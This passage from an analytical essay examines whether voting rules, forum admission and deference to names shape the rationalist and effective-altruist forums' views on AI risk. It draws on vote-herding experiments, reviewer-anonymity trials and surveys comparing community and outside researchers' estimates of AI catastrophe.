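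The same developer said that weak posts, by contrast, usually get some upvotes if they agree with the consensus and some downvotes if they disagree. This is an insider's impression from regularly reviewing posts and votes, not a count, but the developer is conceding part of the critics' case. Under the posting limits, a newcomer who argues badly for the majority view can carry on, while one who argues equally badly against it may have to wait a day between comments. According to the announcement, the site also holds new users to particularly high standards when they write about AI. Those standards are likely to affect outside machine-learning researchers, who arrive as new users and are likely to write about AI.

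The EA Forum later adopted the same automatic limits, mainly because new users were posting a lot of poor AI-generated text. One user replied that a committed group could use strong downvotes to silence people it disagreed with, and proposed applying the limits only when about two-thirds of the votes on someone's work were negative. The team promised to consider this after seeing how the limits worked.

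### Admission to the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum selects both its members and its posts. According to its *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), doing professional alignment work, even very good work, is not enough for membership. An invitation is likely only after several existing members are excited about a person's writing. Members can also promote any LessWrong post or comment to the Alignment Forum, which keeps separate karma scores that change only when people with voting rights there vote.

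A researcher who had applied three times without an answer objected in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* (2021). An administrator apologized and said that the team did not answer applications individually, but took them into account when it next invited people. The administrator said that being a member was closer to being a curator than an author. Almost every researcher the team consulted while planning the site had refused to take part in an open forum, because they expected poor discussion. The administrator added that most academic discussion is closed too, and that few fields let outsiders comment on as much of it.

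The researcher replied that anyone can submit a paper to a conference and take part if it is accepted, and had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the Alignment Forum. The researcher added that colleagues would react badly to learning that the only way onto a forum on AI safety was to post on a site about rationality and hope a member noticed.

In August 2021 the forum made it easier for outsiders to submit work directly. Reviewers now decide on each submission within three days and give at least a one-sentence reason for a rejection. Meanwhile the text appears on LessWrong, where its reception can affect the decision. These changes address much of the complaint about access, but current members still have a large say in who joins. Because only those 50 to 100 people have that say, and outsiders have no vote, admission could preserve shared assumptions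 more effectively than weighted voting does. Whether it has done so would depend on the views of the people the forum turned away, which it has not reported.

### What the data on votes show

The most useful data come from posts that appear on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, because two audiences vote on the same text. An EA Forum user collected 189 posts that authors had cross-posted between March and September 2025, sorted them by topic, and fitted a regression that predicts a post's LessWrong karma from its EA Forum karma.

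| Topic, in the analyst's categories | Posts | LessWrong karma per 100 on the EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
| AI safety, hypothetical | 71 | 150 |
| AI safety, practical | 31 | 97 |
| AI safety, factual | 32 | 80 |
| "Maximization" | 24 | 42 |
| Other causes | 11 | 34 |

A busier site will give more karma to everything, so comparing rows is more informative than looking at any single number. For each point of karma they received on the EA Forum, hypothetical posts about AI safety earned almost twice as much on LessWrong as factual ones, and more than four times as much as posts about other causes. Karma therefore depends heavily on what an audience likes to read about, even when two audiences overlap as much as these do.

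The model accounts for 59 percent of the variation in LessWrong karma, but the analyst forced the predictions through zero, which changes what the percentage measures and usually makes it larger. Authors also chose which posts to share on both sites, and the data leave out any that they copied across by hand. More importantly, the regression can't show whether readers reward agreement, because the analyst recorded each post's topic but not its position. A post arguing that AI takeover is unlikely could be counted under the same topic as one arguing that it is nearly certain.

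Another EA Forum user asked whether karma tracks the value of research. For eight of the first ten posts to win the forum's prize, the user compared karma with the researcher Nuño Sempere's estimates of their impact, measured in "quality-adjusted research papers". The correlation was 0.4, with a p-value of 0.3, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would occur about three times in ten if there were no real relationship. With eight posts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9.

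The fitted relationship also gave implausible results. It implied that a particularly important paper should get 475 karma, when the user thought about 10,000 would be right, and that a good blog post and a thoughtful comment should differ by less than half a point. The sample included only prize-winning posts, which excluded most of the weak ones and could hide a stronger relationship across the whole forum. The impact figures were also one person's judgments. The exercise therefore provides almost no evidence about whether karma identifies valuable research.

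### The dispute over weighted votes

In 2022 an EA Forum user complained that weighted voting was making groupthink worse. The user argued that the people with the most karma are usually the most active, and that the most active are usually the most committed to the movement's existing beliefs. Their posts would have had an advantage anyway, the user said, and the weights added to it. The user had written fewer than a dozen posts but already had a strong vote worth 5 points, which they thought was too much.

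Czynski, a LessWrong user, made a related argument in *weighted voting delenda est* ("weighted voting must be destroyed"). Readers can see respected people's reasons when they write something, but not when their heavy votes raise the standing of other people's posts. Czynski feared that readers would come to assume prominent users were right, and that hiding the scores from oneself would not help while everyone else could still see them.

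One reply named writers who had arrived as unknowns and gone on to shape the site. In the June 2026 rankings, John Wentworth, one of those named, was fourth, and Daniel Kokotajlo was sixteenth. Newcomers can therefore earn heavy votes, but both men write about the dangers of advanced AI, so their rise doesn't show that a newcomer who doubted those dangers could do the same.

Defenders of weighting mainly argue that it protects a site from sudden popularity. A LessWrong user recalled that it was originally meant, in part, to keep rapid growth from overwhelming the site and its culture. One of the site's developers has compared LessWrong with Reddit, where a post that reaches the front page draws votes from crowds who know little about the community it came from. Weighting also makes scores more stable and easier to compare. A critic could reply that protecting a culture from newcomers also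 protects its mistakes. Growing public interest in AI strengthens both this criticism and the argument for protection.

The EA Forum debated the system again in 2025, when a user posted a *Poll* on whether vote power should scale with karma. Toby Tremlett, who worked on the forum, replied on April 28 that weighted votes helped keep moderation sustainable and that he usually agreed when voters pushed a post below zero. Another participant described a case in which three users with strong votes of 9, 8 and 7 points downvote a comment and nine others give it ordinary upvotes worth 2 points each. The comment ends at −6, so a quarter of the voters have hidden a comment that the rest liked. The participant wanted no more than a third of the votes on either side to count as strong when the site decides whether to hide a comment.

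A respondent who opposed the weights pointed out that people who disliked the karma system enough to leave could not vote in the poll. The same selection effect would make the results of almost any survey of current users too favorable.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether high-karma users judge posts better than other people do. One user made this point in reply to Czynski and asked for evidence that they judge worse. The user who believes they first proposed weighted voting on LessWrong agreed with Czynski about the danger but thought the benefits might outweigh it. Neither forum appears to have tested the question, although LessWrong has much of what a test would need. Each year its users vote again on older posts, after there has been time to see which ideas held up. The site's staff could check whether the original votes of high-karma or low-karma users better predicted those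 later results. A fair test would also need some judges from outside the forum, because the annual voters may share the original voters' assumptions.

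## Experiments on visible scores and author names

Vote records can't show whether a post has a high score because it is good or because early votes attracted later ones. Experimenters can test this by adding votes at random or by hiding the author's name from randomly chosen readers. Researchers have done both on large news sites with many thousands of comments, but the only such experiment on LessWrong covered 17 posts.

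### A false first vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, worked with an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months they randomly divided 101,281 new comments into three groups: 4,049 got a false upvote as soon as they appeared, 1,942 got a false downvote, and 95,290 got neither.

The next person to see a falsely upvoted comment was 32 percent more likely to upvote it. If 50 in every 1,000 viewers would normally upvote a comment, 66 would do so after the false upvote. These comments ended up with scores 25 percent higher on average than untreated ones. The site listed comments by time, so the extra vote couldn't have moved a comment up the page, which means people were responding to the score itself.

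False downvotes had no lasting effect on average. They attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting an unfair score, and the two roughly cancelled out.

*Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports little sign that the false votes attracted a different kind of voter. Similar people upvoted more often when they saw a higher score, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions, not from the score drawing in people who would have upvoted anyway.

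The effect also depended on the topic. According to MIT News, false upvotes raised scores in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, asked whether more subjective topics are more prone to herding. If they are, a forum post on how likely AI takeover is should be more vulnerable than one reporting a measurement. But the 4,049 upvoted comments were spread over seven topics, which left few in each, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in some of them.

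*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a similar experiment on 93,019 Reddit posts and 96,486 comments, with different results.

| What received the false vote | Final score after a false upvote | Final score after a false downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed news site | 25% higher | About the same |
| Posts on Reddit | 11% higher | 5% lower |
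| Comments on Reddit | No clear change | 37% lower |

Reddit ranks posts and comments by score, so a single early vote also changes how many people see them. That may be why downvoted comments did not recover there. LessWrong's ranking also depends partly on score, which makes Reddit the closer comparison. But the Reddit averages are less reliable than they look because a few very popular posts dominate them. In a simple comparison of averages, the effects on posts became statistically significant only after Glenski and Weninger removed the top 1 percent of scores.

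In both experiments most people kept using their own judgment. In a full information cascade, the false votes would have had far larger effects. But an unpopular argument could still lose a good part of its audience because of an early downvote, and on Reddit other users did not offset the loss.

### Hiding usernames

In *Identity effects in social media*, Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (2023) measured how much identity cues affect votes. An identity cue is anything shown beside a text that tells the reader who wrote it, such as a username. For 89 weeks, they hid the commenter's username in a random 5 percent of views on a social news site, so the same comment was seen both with and without its author's name. The experiment covered 346,559 comments by 3,725 people, with 11.9 million named views and 632,000 anonymous ones.

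On average, seeing a commenter's name made little difference. Readers who could see the name were about 5 percent more likely to upvote a comment and about 7 percent more likely to reply. The effect on downvotes was too small to distinguish from zero.

The effect of showing names differed greatly between authors. Taylor and colleagues measured each author's reputation by the average score of their comments over the previous three days. Showing the name helped authors with good reputations and hurt those with bad ones. Among the 149 most active commenters, showing the name had a statistically significant effect on upvotes for 28, when about seven would be expected by chance.

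The study's best-known figure, "up to 61 percent" of the variation in voting, comes from this comparison of reputations. Authors with better reputations get fewer downvotes even from people who can't see their names, perhaps because they write better comments. The gap is wider when the names are visible. The table shows the change in the chance of a vote, in percentage points per view, for each one-unit rise in reputation.

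| Type of vote | Change with the name hidden | Further change with the name shown | Share that depends on the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvote | +0.424 | +0.163 | 0.163 / 0.587 = 28% |
| Downvote | −0.129 | −0.199 | 0.199 / 0.328 = 61% |

So 61 percent of the link between a good reputation and fewer downvotes appears only when viewers can see the name. The figure is not a share of all voting. MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works, wrongly stated in its announcement, *New research on identity cues in social media* (2022), that identity cues explained over half of the variance in decisions to upvote or downvote. The study's whole statistical model, which also accounts for who voted and who wrote the comment, explains only about 7 percent of the variance in upvotes and 4 percent in downvotes.

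Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, reran the analysis on the original data and reported a range of 15 to 60 percent, compared with 28 to 61 percent in the original. Their 15 percent is for replies, which the original range left out. For votes alone, their range is 26 to 60 percent, which is closer to the original.

Personal history mattered more than general reputation. If an author had upvoted all of a viewer's recent comments, showing the author's name raised the viewer's chance of upvoting by a further 2.5 percentage points, on a site where about 4 percent of views led to an upvote. Only 8 percent of author–viewer pairs had any recent history of this kind. The share is probably higher on a small forum where the same few hundred people comment on each other's work, so favors and grudges could matter more there.

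None of this proves that names made people's votes worse. If an author is usually right, it makes sense for a reader with little time to take the name into account. Taylor and colleagues simulated a site that ranked comments using only the past votes each author had received from people who couldn't see the author's name. This method was as good as the usual one at finding comments that people would upvote, and better at avoiding ones they would downvote. But the simulation also measured success by anonymous votes, which assumes that people vote better when they don't know the author.

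The design also can't show what a site without names would be like. Nearly everyone who voted on a comment had seen who wrote it, and their votes could have influenced the few who had not.

### The LessWrong experiment

In February 2012 a LessWrong user noticed that many of the site's top posts had a first comment beginning with the word "Upvoted". The comment might have encouraged other people to upvote, or good posts might have attracted that kind of comment. In *LW anchoring experiment*, gwern (2013) set out to test this with a second account that nobody would connect to him. After publishing a post, he flipped a coin. If it landed heads, he used the second account to comment "Upvoted" with a stock reason such as "very interesting". If it landed tails, he commented "Downvoted" with a reason such as "not very interesting". He never used that account to vote on the post. He recruited a few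 other frequent authors to do the same, and recorded each post's karma after a month.

He ended up with 17 posts:

| First comment | Karma of each post | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Upvoted" (8 posts) | 10, 19, 20, 22, 49, 50, 62, 120 | 44.0 | 35.5 |
| "Downvoted" (9 posts) | 9, 11, 11, 16, 19, 20, 23, 33, 45 | 20.8 | 19 |

The praised posts earned more than twice as much karma on average as the criticized posts, but much of the gap comes from one post by the user Yvain, which scored 120. Without it, the mean for praised posts falls to 33.1 and the median to 22, only three points above the median for criticized posts.

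gwern used a rank test, which compares the order of the scores rather than their size, so that one huge score can't dominate the result. The p-value was 0.11 with Yvain's post and 0.20 without it, so chance could explain the gap.

This result is compatible with a large effect or none. In a separate analysis, gwern replaced Yvain's score with the average of the other praised posts. The plausible effect of praise over criticism then ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 32. An effect as large as the one on the news site would add about 5 points to a post that would otherwise earn 21. Even without Yvain's score, the scores are so scattered that an experimenter would need about 145 posts in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

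gwern also tried a Poisson model, which gave a tiny p-value. The model assumes that karma points arrive independently, in which case the variance of the scores should be about equal to their mean. Among the criticized posts it was more than six times the mean, so the small p-value is not trustworthy.

The experiment also had practical problems. At least two of the recruited authors stopped posting the comments, and there was no control group of posts without a planted comment. Vladimir Nesov, another user, thought the stock reasons were so odd that readers would take them as neither praise nor criticism.

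The planted comments produced a clearer result. Empty praise ended with an average karma of about −0.3, and empty criticism with about −6.4. The gap was plausibly between roughly 2 and 10 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. gwern concluded that LessWrong was hostile to badly argued criticism but not to "fluffy praise". Nesov had seen the same thing elsewhere on the site, where people voted silly but friendly comments back up to zero. He called this a dangerous vulnerability, because it mildly rewarded people who conformed without thinking well.

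This double standard could discourage weak criticism more than weak agreement, as the developer of LessWrong's posting limits also suspected. But readers may have wanted to spare authors the unpleasantness of an unfounded "Downvoted", which an unfounded "Upvoted" doesn't cause. The experiment also did not concern agreement about AI, and LessWrong has changed a great deal since 2013.

### Named and anonymous reviewers

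Most of the evidence so far comes from people reading the news. Machine-learning researchers might pay less attention to names when they judge technical work. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on this from the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). The experiment randomly split the conference's papers and reviewers into two halves. Reviewers first scored each paper alone, then discussed it in writing on a forum with the paper's other reviewers. They could see each other's names in only one of the halves.

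The researchers counted professors and professional research staff as senior, and postdocs and graduate students as junior. They then compared reviewers' original scores with the final decision on papers that had at least one reviewer of each kind, 242 in each half. With names visible, a senior reviewer's score was closest to the decision for 50 percent of papers and a junior reviewer's for 25 percent. With names hidden, the figures were 40 and 29 percent. The remaining papers were ties. The difference between the two halves had a p-value of 0.04.

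Senior reviewers wrote fewer messages when their names were visible, about 0.40 per paper compared with 0.49, so they did not gain this influence by talking more. Junior reviewers wrote about the same number either way, so they do not seem to have held back when names were visible. The person who made the final decision could see everyone's name in both halves of the experiment, which suggests that the extra influence came from how reviewers responded to each other.

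The evidence is modest. A p-value of 0.04 is weak when the researchers also compared the halves on several other measures, and nearly two-thirds of reviewers' assignments involved no discussion messages. The researchers also didn't check whether hiding names improved the decisions, which matters because senior reviewers may deserve more influence. But if the effect is real, deference to status also occurs in the research community that critics present as an alternative to the forums.

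Rastogi and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments on whether reviewers follow each other's opinions. In one, reviewers who saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers changed their own 47 percent of the time, and they lowered high scores much more often than they raised low ones. The other, a randomized trial at a conference, found no sign that reviewers follow whoever speaks first in a discussion. Unlike forum readers, who often see a post's score before reading it, reviewers in a conference discussion have already read the paper and committed to a score.

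### Tools for hiding names and scores

Forum users have been able to hide scores and author names for years. LessWrong had an "anti-kibitzer" for this by 2012, and GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong and the EA Forum, has a button that does the same. Users have also written browser scripts that hide names and karma on both forums. One user who wrote a set of these scripts suggested reading, voting and commenting with names and karma hidden, then revealing them to form an overall view. This lets readers form an independent impression before they consider an author's track record.

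Even when a reader hides author names, other users who can see them still partly determine the order of posts. Some users have therefore asked for changes to the site itself. *The Forum should consider anonymizing names*, a post on the EA Forum, proposed hiding authors' names until the reader clicks, or trying a week of anonymity. The post acknowledged having no concrete evidence that visible names did harm. Other users have suggested hiding names or scores only for a post's first few days, or letting authors choose to hide the scores on their own posts.

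Several people who replied to the proposal found names useful for deciding what to read. One worried that anonymity would make it easier for authors to write harmful things, although showing the name when a reader clicks avoids most of that problem. Another pointed out that organizations use the EA Forum for job advertisements, fundraising and annual reports, whose authors are obvious even if the site hides their names.

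Nobody appears to have measured how any of these tools affects votes or judgment. One EA Forum user called a hiding extension a "game changer", but people who install such a tool already believe they need it. Another user suggested that the Centre for Effective Altruism hide authors from one group of users and publish the difference in clicks and karma. Neither forum seems to have published such a test.

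### Long posts and specialist readers

The experiments on news sites measured quick reactions to short comments. Names and scores should affect a specialist's vote less after an hour spent reading a technical post, because the specialist then has much more information than a username. The UAI result suggests that names still have some effect.

Names and scores also influence whether forum readers open a long post. The news experiments did not measure this effect, because viewers already had the comment in front of them. If a famous name doubles the number of people who start reading a post, it can double the post's karma without changing anyone's opinion of it. Posts by established authors on LessWrong also start with a higher score, which works much like a false upvote.

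Staff at LessWrong or the EA Forum could test how visible scores and author names affect reading and voting. For each reader and each new post, the site would decide at random whether to show the author's name and, separately, whether to show the score. It would record who opened the post, how long they stayed and how they voted. Because regulars may recognize a colleague's style or research topic, staff would exclude posts whose authors are obvious and ask a sample of readers to guess the author.

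Such a test needs many readers. Suppose 5 percent of readers upvote a post when the name is hidden. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 6 percent, the site would need about 8,100 views with the name hidden and as many with it shown. To detect a rise to 5.25 percent, which is proportionally similar to the average effect on the news site, it would need about 122,000 of each, and more if the same people account for many of the views. To measure how early votes build on each other, the site would also have to hide some posts' scores from everyone for the first few days, because a visible score influences readers' votes, which then change the score.

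The site would then have to find out whether names and scores make votes less accurate. Before the experiment, researchers could sort posts by whether they support or challenge the majority view of AI risk. Specialists from inside and outside the forum, including skeptical machine-learning researchers, would rate the same posts without seeing names or karma. If votes cast with authors' names hidden match those ratings better, deference is making the forum's judgment worse. The most informative posts would be those by little-known authors that challenge the majority and that specialists rate highly. If these posts do much better with names hidden, readers have been overlooking good work because of who wrote it.

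## Surveys of how far readers share beliefs about AI risk

Nobody appears to have asked forum readers and machine-learning researchers the same question about AI risk at about the same time, which would be necessary to find out whether the readers share priors. The existing surveys used different questions in different years, and those inside the community went mostly to its leaders and researchers, who are a small part of the forums' audience.

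### Leaders and alignment researchers

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organizers asked that year's attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent.

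The question didn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mainly of disasters such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another applied the term only to futures in which few or none of humanity's values survive. So some of the spread in answers comes from respondents interpreting the question differently.

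The guests also disagreed about where resources should go. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power. The group as a whole leaned slightly toward spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, the threat most closely associated with alignment research. Guests who expected human-level AI by 2032 tended to want more spending on preventing such a takeover, while those who expected human-level AI later tended to want less.

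*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reported a similar range from an older survey, which 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and similar organizations answered. It asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20 and 30 percent, respectively, and individual answers ran from about 2 to 98 percent.

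In 2017 Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organizations would assign a probability above 10 percent to a claim much like the one in his first question. In 2021, 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organizations (58 percent) answered above 10 percent. He thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but he took the result as a reason to doubt his original prediction.

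A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Existential risk from AI survey results* thought the survey's wording encouraged high estimates, because the future is unlikely to go as well as it possibly could. The commenter also recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65 percent in a similar 2020 survey when they expected respected effective altruists to say 10, though they gave their real number anyway. If others felt the same and adjusted their answers, social pressure would have lowered the reported risk.

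### The dispute over the summit survey

When the organizers published the summit results, one critic described an echo-chamber effect. The Centre had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, and had given them a reading list featuring memos by some of the most central people in that cluster. In several of the memos, the writers argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeovers. The Centre had then polled the guests and presented the result as agreement among "leaders and key thinkers". The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

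One of the organizers accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had influenced people much. The team recommended some memos at the start but soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes. A few of the team's recommendations did poorly. The organizer also thought many people had probably answered the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, but lacked complete data on this. The organizer's main impression from the survey was that views varied widely.

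The memos could explain why so many guests wanted more work on AI-enabled takeovers. They are less likely to explain the median risk of 25 percent, which depends more on who was invited. If the organizers kept the time of each response, they could check whether the memos increased support for work on takeovers by comparing responses from before and after the memos appeared.

Another commenter was more concerned about averaging across all attendees than about who was invited. This person named five groups that the critic's description left out: people around MIRI, advocates of pausing AI, academic machine-learning researchers, people at Anthropic, and a loose group interested in the social and political side of safety. The commenter thought each group has only a few real thought leaders, and that averaging over everyone at a large event hides them. The commenter thought a better test of diversity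 would be whether the organizers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus. One attendee thought about two and a half of the five groups were decently represented.

### Forum readers

In 2024, AE Studio, a company that works on alignment, came closer to surveying forum users by recruiting about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists, almost all through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Participants said how far they agreed with various statements and then predicted how their community would answer. AE Studio did not ask them for the probability of a catastrophe.

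Alignment researchers and effective altruists both misjudged the views of their own communities. Most alignment researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. Effective altruists predicted that others in their community would rate existential risks, including AI, at 4.43 on a five-point scale of how promising a cause is. The actual average was 3.84, lower than for global health or animal welfare. A reader who wrongly believes that everyone else is worried may keep quiet about their own doubts, which makes the forum look more uniform than it is.

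A researcher who runs larger surveys of effective altruists disputed the result about causes. In those surveys, the most engaged members put AI risk and biosecurity first, while less engaged members gave more weight to global poverty. The two teams had asked different questions, and a person who calls every cause "promising" still has to choose among them when setting a budget. Both sets of results show a community divided over how much AI matters, which is some evidence that the EA Forum's audience is not uniform.

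LessWrong users have run a census in most years since 2009. Nearly a quarter of the 558 respondents in 2023 had never registered an account, so the census is one of the few surveys to reach people who only read the site. Respondents had similar backgrounds. Of those who gave their sex at birth, 89 percent were male. Fifty-six percent worked or studied in computing, including 16 percent in AI, and 38 percent had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's Sequences. Sixty-four percent leaned toward consequentialism, compared with 23 percent of philosophers in the figures Cremer cited.

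Respondents' beliefs about danger varied more than their backgrounds. The census included a question on the probability of global catastrophe, from AI or anything else, and the middle half of the 493 answers ranged from 30 to 80 percent. The published results give only a label for the question, so it is unclear whether a high number meant danger or safety, but the spread is wide either way. Respondents also rated the statement that claims about the imminent end of the world are "always hyperbolic and exaggerated". The median was 2 on a five-point scale, which is on the disagree side, but at least a quarter chose 4 or 5. Neither question was specifically about AI, so the answers don't measure how far readers agree about it.

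The blog Astral Codex Ten shares many readers with LessWrong, and 5,975 people took its survey in 2025. The highlights in *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) do not include AI risk, but they show that comments can give a misleading impression of readers' opinions. The blog's author had the impression that nearly everyone commenting on his posts about crime wanted harsher punishment, but 86 percent of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter. The most visible opinions on LessWrong could also differ from its readers' opinions.

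In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) asked forum users questions that a panel of 14 alignment researchers had already answered, and promised a report comparing the two groups. Forum users chose whether to take part, and the panel includes several people already well known in the community, so the comparison would provide little evidence about outsiders.

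### AI researchers at large

The best-known survey of outsiders comes from AI Impacts, a research organization that has asked AI researchers for forecasts since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. One question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and some participants received a version limited to the next 100 years. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of respondents answered 5 percent or more.

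In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked EA Forum users for more recent surveys. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied in July 2025 that the results of a later round, its 2024 survey, should be out soon.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London team (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked about worries instead of probabilities. They analyzed responses collected in June and July 2024 from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted the 3,718 answers into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent.

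That last figure depends on how they drew the categories. They counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0 percent, along with advanced AI (2.0 percent), general worries about safety (1.6 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent). Their example of disempowerment was a fear that people will lose power as AI systems become more capable, which many forum users would call an existential risk. The five categories add up to 12 percent, and the combined share could be lower because one answer could fall into several categories. Even at 12 percent, roughly nine in ten researchers named something else.

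Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. The second group was five times as likely to name hype. Two researchers could therefore differ over existential risk because they disagree about what is technically possible, even if neither has considered any argument about alignment.

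*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked 111 people how strongly they agreed with nine statements about AI. Most were academics, many of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control and expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation.

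Field asked safety researchers and outsiders the same questions at the same time, so their answers can be compared directly. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
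| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differ widely on the first three statements and much less on the last two. Overall, 77 percent of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 percent thought such risks were overstated. Evidently, people can take the subject seriously while being skeptical of the forums' level of alarm.

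However, the survey included very few safety researchers, apparently only seven, since all their averages are multiples of one-seventh. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, so they may be more alike than safety researchers in general.

### Why the averages cannot be subtracted

The surveys differ too much for the 20-point gap between the summit's median of 25 percent and AI Impacts' 5 percent to show how much the community adds to people's alarm. The summit question covered every cause of disaster up to 2100, while AI Impacts asked only about AI and gave many people no deadline. The answers are also more than two years apart, and the field changed a great deal in between. The summit's organizers invited people because they worked on existential risk, so the selection effect described earlier would produce a gap even if nobody had ever changed their mind.

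The London result cannot be compared with either median, because it concerns people's top worries and the medians are probabilities. A researcher who gives AI a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction may still worry most about disinformation, which is happening now, while another may put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and still worry about it most.

Most people who received these surveys did not answer them.

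| Survey | People contacted | Answers used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger | about 117 | 44 | 38% |
| AI Impacts | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Field | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |

O’Donovan's team gives a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey.

About 1,390 of AI Impacts' respondents gave a probability of 5 percent or more. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have given less, the true share among all those contacted would be only 7.5 percent. If they would all have given 5 percent or more, it would be 92.5 percent. Neither extreme is plausible, but even with the survey's large sample, only evidence about the people who did not respond can narrow the range.

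Some of that evidence is anecdotal. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read AI Impacts' questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them were written from the point of view of people who already expected doom, and he objected that for some questions respondents had to assume machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered but later regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she does most requests from strangers. She suspected that junior people and those eager to be heard were more likely to reply.

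Grace defended asking the question because people want to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also rejects the suggestion that only a handful of people answered the questions about extinction. The survey had two types of extinction question, which 97 and 95 percent of respondents answered. These rates rule out the possibility that skeptics started the survey and then skipped those questions, but they don't account for people like Dietterich, who never started it.

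O'Donovan and colleagues, the London team, write that the framing of the AI Impacts survey undermines its value, and they present their 3 percent figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative risks. Their open question avoids suggesting extinction to respondents, but it can't detect people who take extinction seriously and rank it second.

Small changes in wording can change estimates substantially. *2022 AI expert survey results*, a summary of an earlier AI Impacts round, describes two ways of asking when machines will match people at every task. The combined forecast was 29 years when researchers were asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and 46 years when they were asked for the probability after a given number of years. The effect can be far larger for rare events. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate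 of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

One EA Forum commenter concluded that most machine-learning researchers have no settled probability of catastrophe and produce a number only when asked. If so, the groups differ partly because LessWrong users have more practice stating such probabilities, which may make their answers steadier, though not necessarily more accurate.

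### How widely the answers are spread

The spread of answers matters at least as much as the average in judging whether readers share priors. The middle half of the summit guests' estimates of existential risk ranged from 14 to 50 percent. Moving someone from the bottom of that range to the top would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6, roughly the same as moving someone from AI Impacts' median of 5 percent to the summit's median of 25 percent. If the answers are taken at face value, two fairly typical guests at the summit could be as far apart as the typical guest and the typical AI researcher.

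None of the 59 summit respondents gave a probability below 5 percent, while about half of AI Impacts' respondents gave 5 percent or less. The summit's broader question probably raised some answers, but it is unlikely to explain why there were no low ones. An author addressing such a group would find much disagreement over whether the risk is 15 or 60 percent, but almost nobody who thought it was 1 percent.

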